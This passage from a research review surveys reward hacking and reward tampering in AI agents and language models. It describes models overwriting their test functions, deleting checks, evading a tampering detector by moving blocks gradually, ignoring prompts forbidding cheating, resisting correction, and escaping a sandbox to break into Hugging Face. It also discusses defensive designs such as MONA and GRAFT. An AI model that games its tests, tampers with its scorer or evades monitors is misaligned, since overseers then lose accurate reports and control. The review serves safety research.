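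The documents had described these methods, so we can't tell from the study whether a model would discover them unaided. The study does show that a cheating model may have changed in ways that can't be detected from its scores. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Anthropic published a similar finding in August 2026.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so.

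In about the first ten training steps, the models rewrote the test function in many of their answers but earned little reward, because their own programs could not pass the new tests. They then mostly tried to solve the problems, with limited success. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now using statements that checked nothing, and this soon became their main strategy. The same sequence appeared in all five repetitions with both models.

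Wu and Tang call the first stage failed hacking, but the model may not have been trying to cheat. Programmers often write a few tests to go with a function, and a model with that habit would have overwritten the evaluator without meaning to. A model trying to cheat would be unlikely to write real tests that its own program fails. If the overwriting was accidental, training did not depend on a rare act of tampering, because a common and harmless habit was only a small change away from it. Tampering could then become common despite the two-action calculation, in which rare tampering tends to stay rare.

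Whether the models went back to rewriting depended on how much reward they could get by solving problems. A model whose code always compiles averages 0.8 if it solves 10% of its problems and 2.9 if it solves 80%. A successful rewrite always earns 3.5, so the weaker model has far more to gain from rewriting. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to rewriting, while the less capable Llama model still returned to it. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update made both models return to rewriting sooner.

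They also measured activity inside the models that corresponded to three ideas: taking a shortcut, deceiving someone, and knowing that a grader would check the work. Of the three, the shortcut activity rose most closely with the rewriting. This is some evidence that these two models had not learned to think about their grader, though results from models this small may not apply to o3.

Wu and Tang acknowledge that developers don't normally give a model write access to its tests, and that removing this access is generally simpler than any fix to the model itself. Their experiment shows what happens when someone sets the permissions incorrectly.

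### How much of today's cheating is tampering

The most recent comparison of models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments and each variant runs five times.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
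|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and the bottom are far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If each scenario had only one variant, Astra's 0.8% would be one run out of 125.

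The headline figures are upper limits on tampering in these scenarios, and the real share could be much smaller. Faisal lists three kinds of behaviour that the test counts: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. This was reckless, but it was not short-circuiting, because the agent did free up the space and the measurement of free space was accurate.

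Other tests also define cheating broadly. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule, and it did not prompt any model to do so. NIST, the US standards agency, has a separate category for agents that solve a task using information they were not supposed to have, such as a published solution, which makes the score misleading without changing the scorer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks where they could skip a verification step, infer an answer from stray data, or tamper with the functions used in evaluation. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that the models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes and often seemed to present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

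The benchmark *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could either write the expected test answers into their programs or edit the test files. Writing in the answers is gaming, because the tests still run as intended, while editing the files is tampering. Gabor and colleagues checked for file edits separately, and also used hidden extra tests and a language model as judge. The judge worked very well on clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. *EvilGenie* reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

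Only rough figures exist for how often tampering happens in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 217 as reward hacking, 87 as faking a metric, 45 (about 1.2%) as tampering with tests, and 1,566 as agents doing more than anyone had asked. The complaints are unverified, and the count for test tampering may be too low because users are more likely to notice a deleted file than an altered test. But the figures suggest that tampering is a small part of what goes wrong when people use these systems.

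### When an instruction leaves room

Breaking a rule counts as cheating only if the rule is clear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's Astra plays chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, this was a test of "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final report.

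Hoang then added a short file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out using its own knowledge and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five.

A model that used the engine in 40% of games would have about an 8% chance of not using it in any of five. But Hoang also tried 41 shorter wordings three times each, then ran ten new games with each of the best five wordings.

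| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| The original "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own reasoning" in the prompt instead | 1 of 10 |
| Definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Using an engine is not tampering under any of these wordings, because Astra played legal moves and the program recorded real wins. Whether it was even gaming the test depends on what the test was for. Developers train Astra to use tools, so it could reasonably have counted a tool as part of its ability. Most people would assume that a test of chess ability excludes engines, as Hoang partly accepts, but missing an implied rule is a different fault from breaking a rule the model has understood.

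Under the clearer wordings, Astra accepted a near-certain score of 0 when it could have won with one command. An agent seeking the highest recorded score by any means would have used the engine anyway. But an agent seeking the grader's approval might have stopped if it took the definition as a sign of what the grader would accept, so the result doesn't rule out that kind of reward-seeking.

Brendan Long, commenting on the experiment, objects that the fix came too late to be much use. Hoang could try dozens of wordings and see which one worked, but someone who gives an agent a real task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean, and cannot list everything they would not want.

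Clearer instructions also had much less effect on o3. METR ran one of its tasks 20 times with each of several prompts. In the part of the results that MIRI reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when METR asked it to use the intended method. The difference is small enough that the request may have had no effect. Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference either. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with work that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thinks the model could probably tell that the scenario was artificial.

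*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 cheated more than four other models, often despite instructions, but that small changes to a prompt could greatly affect the models' behaviour. The difficulty of the task may matter as much as the wording. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* gave four leading models a sorting task that was impossible in some versions. In those versions, the agents often altered the outcome of the tests even when the prompt prohibited it, and often admitted that this was dishonest. Ambiguous instructions can't explain those cases. Wu and Tang's small models likewise went back to rewriting tests when honest work earned too little reward.

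Other agents' behavior can also influence an agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Vaid told the agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing other agents' work. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. An agent could reasonably treat that label as information about the rules, much as Astra may have treated the definition. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Cheating to pass a check is mostly gaming, so these experiments don't show whether tampering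 would spread as easily.

### After the score has changed

According to the formal arguments, an agent with a guaranteed reward will either do nothing useful or protect its supply of reward. The systems in this section changed a score to complete a task, and none is known to have then defended the altered scorer to keep receiving reward.

Wu and Tang's models came closest to giving up work. Once they could write tests that checked nothing, they largely stopped trying to solve the problems, because a correct program earned no more reward than a useless one. Eurisko as a whole kept working, and H59 depended on this because it got its credit from other rules' discoveries. Lenat had difficulty stopping H59 because of the program's open design, not because the rule resisted.

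o3 usually made no effort to hide what it had done. Its programs tended to fail in obvious ways when METR looked at them, and the model described its methods openly. In the graphics task it arranged for later timing checks to fail as well, but those checks belonged to the same task.

Two experiments came closest to showing a model protecting its reward. Denison and colleagues' model tried to avoid detection in seven cases, and the model in Anthropic's study sabotaged the detection tool. A survival agent would have good reason to do both, but so would a model that had only learned to conceal misconduct. Neither model secured its future reward by these actions.

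Most of these agents had little future reward to protect, because a typical test ends when the agent hands in its work, and nothing it does to the scorer raises its score on the next test. The fact that they didn't guard their reward is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would behave if it worked with the same scorer for months.

But short tasks don't necessarily keep the damage small. The Hugging Face break-in that Meinke discusses happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes the attack as an attempt to find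 the answers to the test. Hugging Face suffered the break-in whether the agents were stealing answers, which would be gaming, or deceiving the scorer, which could be tampering.

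## Designs that remove the incentive to tamper

Removing a system's ability to edit its own score, as Lenat did with Eurisko, is good practice, but it leaves the system with as much to gain from tampering as before. Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

A different approach is to build a system that would gain nothing by tampering, even with full access. Africa and Ting's "honest" condition is a simple case, since the model could write any grade and the grade never affected its reward. But their training had another source of reward. The problem is much harder when everything an agent learns about its goal comes through a channel it can influence.

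### Five agents in one grid

The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper compares several designs in a new version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Two tiles again let the agent flip the reward function's weights for rocks and diamonds, but the weights now start the wrong way round, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The grid also contains a user, on the tile directly below the agent's starting point. The user sets both weights correctly whenever the agent walks through that tile, but the agent can walk around it.

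The table shows the best strategy for each agent by its own standard. The last column assumes that one diamond and one rock are within reach.

| What the agent maximises | What it does | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Sets both weights to +1 and delivers rocks and diamonds | 0 |
| Its present reward function, foreseeing later changes | Avoids the user and the weight tiles, and delivers rocks | −1 |
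| Its present reward function, ignoring later changes | Walks through the user and delivers diamonds | 1 |
| The intended reward function, inferred from what the user does | Goes to the user first, then delivers diamonds | 1 |
| The reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Works out that this function rewards diamonds, and delivers them | 1 |

### Planning with the present reward function

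At step $k$, the standard agent in the first row maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the grid at step $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the pair of weights in force at that step, and $m$ is the last step. The agent can increase this sum by moving diamonds or by changing the weights. *Current-reward-function optimisation* replaces it with

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

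so that the weights in force now judge every later step. Flipping a weight then adds nothing to the total. The realistic agent in the chess example differs from the hedonistic one in the same way.

Everitt and Hutter credit the idea to Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. A Gödel machine can rewrite even its own reward function, so it needs a standard for judging a rewrite. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the machine evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function.

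An agent of this type can still undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. How it treats the user depends on whether it foresees this reversal.

Suppose an episode lasts 30 steps. The agent can make its first delivery at step 8 by walking through the user, or at step 10 by going around. An agent that foresees the correction predicts that it will deliver a diamond if it takes the direct route, and its present reward function scores that at −1 on each of the 22 remaining steps. It takes the detour instead, which lets it deliver a rock and score 1 on each of 20 steps. An agent that ignores the correction expects to deliver a rock either way, for a total of 22 by the direct route and 20 by the detour, so it takes the direct route. The user then corrects the weights, and the agent plans for diamonds from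 then on.

So an agent that protects its goal from tampering may also protect it from correction. The agent that takes the detour cannot tell a repair from an accident, because both lead to behaviour that its present reward function scores badly. If the weights had been right from the start, the designers would have wanted this caution. Everitt and Hutter conclude that designers have to decide whether it matters more to guard the reward function against accidents or to let the user change it.

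The agent that ignores later changes is open to correction only because it overlooks their effect, the same oversight that led the ignorant Mars rover to damage its own computer. This agent also has no reason to look for the user, and it gets corrected in this grid because the user happens to be on its way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent might deliver rocks until the episode ended. It would also step on a weight tile if the tile lay on the shortest path to a rock.

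Some standard algorithms may already differ in whether they account for later changes. Everitt and Hutter cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which assumes that the best-looking action will follow each step, ignores them. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action that actually follows, seem to take them into account.

These results depend on several assumptions, two of which are familiar from the chess example. The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a step depends on the state of the grid and not on the weights in force at the time.

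If the agent foresees changes to its reward function, the design must also assume that the reward function is uninformative about what will happen next. Suppose the user hurries over whenever a weight changes, and the user's route shows which paths are open. The agent could then have a reason to flip a weight just to see the route. The design doesn't require this assumption if the agent ignores later changes, because the agent then plans as though it will never see the later weights.

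Current-reward-function optimisation also does not prevent an agent from giving its reward function false inputs. An agent rewarded for diamonds can still get reward by placing a fake one on its camera lens, unless the reward function scores the agent's model of the world instead of its latest observation.

### Goals that the agent can learn but not steer

Everitt and Hutter's other approach is for agents that plan for corrections. Such an agent expects to learn more about its goal, so it must not be able to influence what it learns. Technically, the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over everything it might learn, must be the same whatever it does.

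In *direct learning*, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact about the world. It cannot change that fact, and it treats the user's actions as evidence about it. Given assumptions similar to the earlier ones, the agent's only reason to interfere with the evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of corrections, the agent would not learn from that source.

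Designers face the difficulty of specifying how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward. The agent can't learn this relationship from experience because it never observes the intended reward. One proposal is to assume that users act roughly rationally to get what they want, but this assumption doesn't describe evidence the agent has already tampered with.

Mistakes here can bring back resistance to correction. Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure that people want rocks, and its designers have told it that the user is right 90% of the time. When the user says "diamonds", the agent's confidence in rocks falls only to about 92%, so it keeps delivering rocks. It does this because it has judged that the user is probably wrong, not to protect its goal.

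A *counterfactual* agent does not require specifying that relationship. It maximises the reward function that the user would have set if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. After exploring the grid and learning how the user sets the weights, the agent predicts that under this policy the user would have set them to reward diamonds, so it delivers diamonds whatever the actual weights are.

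This agent may ignore a correction that only its real behaviour prompted. Suppose the user sees it crush flowers on the way to the goal and changes the reward to protect them. If the agent had stood next to the user all day, the flowers would have survived and the user would not have made the change. The agent therefore has no reason to follow the new reward.

Both designs can require a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with a motive to gather information. Gathering information is usually desirable, but Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent could do it by forcefully interrogating the user.

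They also suggest a combination in which the agent plans for what it might learn about its goal but ignores the possibility that someone might alter the learning process. It would therefore have no reason to prevent such a change. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the reward function in force. The result would be the agent from the third row of the table, which accepts further corrections.

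### Comparing two predictions of the same reward

An earlier proposal, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), uses the agent's expectations to detect tampering. The agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. This alone doesn't prevent tampering, because the agent can choose its evidence.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that people want diamonds and a 1/3 chance that they want rocks. Delivering the right thing is worth 1 and delivering the wrong thing is worth −1. If it delivers a diamond without tampering, it expects a value of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But it could rig its reward sensor to always read 1 and deliver a rock. A reward of 1 for a rock would convince it that people want rocks, so it would value the result at 1.

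The remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. An action is allowed only if, in every state $s$ that it might lead to and for every possible reward $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Here $B$ is the probability that the agent will observe the reward $r$, and $C$ is the probability that $r$ is the state's true value, given what the agent believes people want. With the sensor fixed at 1, the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 for a rock, but it thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that a rock is worth 1. The two probabilities differ, so the rule forbids the action.

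Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent then values each allowed action $a$ at

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\, u(s)$$

where $u$ ranges over the possible utility functions. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent has no incentive to falsify it. It prefers a diamond, at 1/3, to a rock, at −1/3. It can still learn from the reward when it arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk: deciding to open the fridge should not tell you that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

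This rule works without anyone having to list the forbidden actions or read the agent's internal description of the world. However, $B$ and $C$ must agree exactly whenever the agent has not tampered, because the rule forbids the agent from entering any honest state where they differ even slightly. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving $C$ from $B$ using a few states known to be honest, but they leave open how to do this for a rich set of possible goals.

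The rule was tested against tampering in a toy model with 20 states, some of which falsified the reward. The ordinary agent always went to a state that forced the reward to its maximum of 3. Under most settings, the rule allowed the constrained agent to visit only states that did not falsify the reward. The model and the proof both cover a single action followed by a single reward, a much simpler case than an agent that works for months.

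### A learner that screens its own experience

The agents discussed so far know how their world works, or at least have explicit beliefs about it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) adapted current-reward-function optimisation to neural networks that learn by trial and error.

Whenever such a learner receives a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, it makes two copies of itself. It trains one with the new experience and the other without it, for 5,000 updates each in the grid experiments. It then scores both resulting policies using its current estimate of reward. If the copy trained on the new experience scores lower, the learner discards that experience and restarts the episode.

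One test was a rocks-and-diamonds grid with a switch that changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10. The ordinary learner used the switch. Over ten runs, the screened learner ended up performing about as well as one trained on the true reward. It did similarly well on six other tasks, including one with a robot arm that could hold down a hidden button for a bonus of 50. These tests included some input tampering. However, in a task where stepping into a bucket made every plant look watered, screening worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the plants' real state.

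The learner needs some experience without tampering before it can judge anything. For rocks and diamonds, it first trained in a version of the grid without the switch. In another grid, a learner without this preparation tampered just like the ordinary one, but 300 steps of preparation were enough to prevent tampering in every run.

The evidence that screening is what helps is also weaker than it first appears. Opryshko and colleagues tried leaving it out and freezing the reward estimate after the preparation. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. Screening made a clear difference in a task where the frozen estimate was inaccurate and the frozen version's performance collapsed. Screening made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the robot tasks.

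The method shares a drawback with the agent that takes the detour. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. If the preparation had taught the learner to value rocks, the screen would discard the experience of a correction because it would predict a future with fewer rocks.

### Asking about an action other than the one taken

Another way to weaken the incentive is to break the link between an action and the feedback on it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early version. The feedback is a person's approval of an action. The person already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent tries only to maximise approval at the present step. At each step it draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the person about the other,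 and learns only from the answer.

Suppose an agent can push a diamond, which earns an approval of 1, or step on a tile, which earns 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback it gets. If the agent gets feedback on the action it just took, it receives 1 for pushing and 10 for the tile, so it learns to use the tile. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about separately, each with even odds. When it asks about pushing, it receives 1 if it pushed and 11 if it stepped on the tile, an average of 6. When it asks about the tile, it receives 0 or 10, an average of 5. Tampering adds 5 to both averages, so pushing still earns 1 more than the tile.

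The tests took place in a simulated 3D world where the agent collected apples. The gap between two blocks encoded the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
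| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback that bypassed the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that the agent bumps into the blocks by accident in about 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent tampered no more often than one with nothing to gain from it. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from switching to approval at the present step. An agent trained that way tampered when the blocks were on its route but did not go looking for them. A variant based on Q-learning still tampered in 12% of episodes.

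The detector almost always caught a tampering agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The guarantee for decoupled approval holds only if tampering shifts the feedback on every possible question by the same amount. The weight tiles in the rocks-and-diamonds grid break this assumption, because flipping the rock weight changes the feedback about rocks but not about diamonds. An agent that persuaded its user to like rocks would also break it. The experiments also relied on approval from a network trained on the true rewards, which real developers would not have.

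### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, extended the idea of approval to language models. Ordinary training reinforces an action partly for the rewards that come later, whereas MONA reinforces it only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be. The agent can still follow long plans, but only ones whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

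Flipping the diamond weight before delivering any diamonds earns no immediate reward, so a MONA agent has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves. But if a diamond is already in the goal area and the weight is −1, flipping the weight immediately raises the reward by 2, and only the overseer's disapproval can discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that MONA does not help with exploits that take a single step.

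Researchers tested MONA for tampering in a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. Each box delivered earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver both, which earns more as long as the second box takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent delivered one box. The grid was small enough to solve exactly, and in the main comparison the approval came from a policy that already behaved correctly.

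They also ran two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, so its reward was high and its programs were bad. With MONA the reward was lower, but the programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The model shaped its own reward function, which is close to tampering, but it did so by writing tests that the developers had asked for.

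In the other test, which was for gaming, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the rewarded decision, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

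These results depend on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the summaries hinted at nationality again, because leaking it led to better-scoring decisions. To prevent this, an overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turns out.

A drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cited a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players. They did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems and suggested trying better monitoring first.

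### Using a monitor without putting it in the reward

Monitoring also has a problem when developers train against it, as with the tampering detector. Suppose a monitor in the rocks-and-diamonds grid detects when the agent steps on a weight tile but not when it walks around the user. Penalising what the monitor detects might just teach the agent to avoid the tiles and walk around the user instead.

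*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor to decide which part of a language model learns from an attempt, without changing the attempt's reward. GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to discard. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the discardable set, at double strength. Otherwise it updates both. The developers also train the model without the discardable set, usually on separate problems that the model can't cheat on, and they delete that set before they use the model.

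The main experiment did involve tampering. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It returned both a solution and the function that tested it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could therefore replace the test with one that always passed, remove the check that it had used each number once, or swap in an easier problem. The monitor caught only the first of these.

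| Training method | Attempts with any reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Same added neurons, but no use of the monitor | about 22% |
| GRAFT, after deleting the discardable neurons | 1.6% |

The penalty stopped the model from replacing the test, but it learned to remove the check instead. Developers limited to the monitor's view might have concluded that the model was honest. The GRAFT model solved about 79% of the problems, compared with 60% for the starting model.

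GRAFT leaves the incentive in place. Before the deletion, the model replaced its test in up to 38% of attempts, because doing so still increased its reward. Ward and colleagues think this helped keep the other two tricks from spreading, since a model that already gets full reward from one trick gains nothing by finding another. If so, the method works best when the monitor can detect the easiest way to cheat. If the model discovered only tricks that the monitor missed, training would update both sets of neurons and deletion might not remove the habit.

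The other experiments provide less evidence about tampering. In six toy settings with a very small model, the exploits were forms of gaming, such as adding the word "indeed" to an answer for extra reward. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, learned by imitating recorded programming sessions, about half of which contained cheating. When the researchers then told it to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 new tasks, while the untrained model cheated on about 30%. These results combine different kinds of reward hacking and come from a single training run for each method.

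GRAFT did not always outperform other methods. When the model could cheat on only half of the number problems, the simpler method of asking it to cheat during training and dropping the request afterwards worked equally well. In one version of a toy sorting task, the model learned to attempt the trick on every prompt, so it stopped producing honest answers for training to reinforce. A plain penalty taught it slightly more about sorting than GRAFT did.
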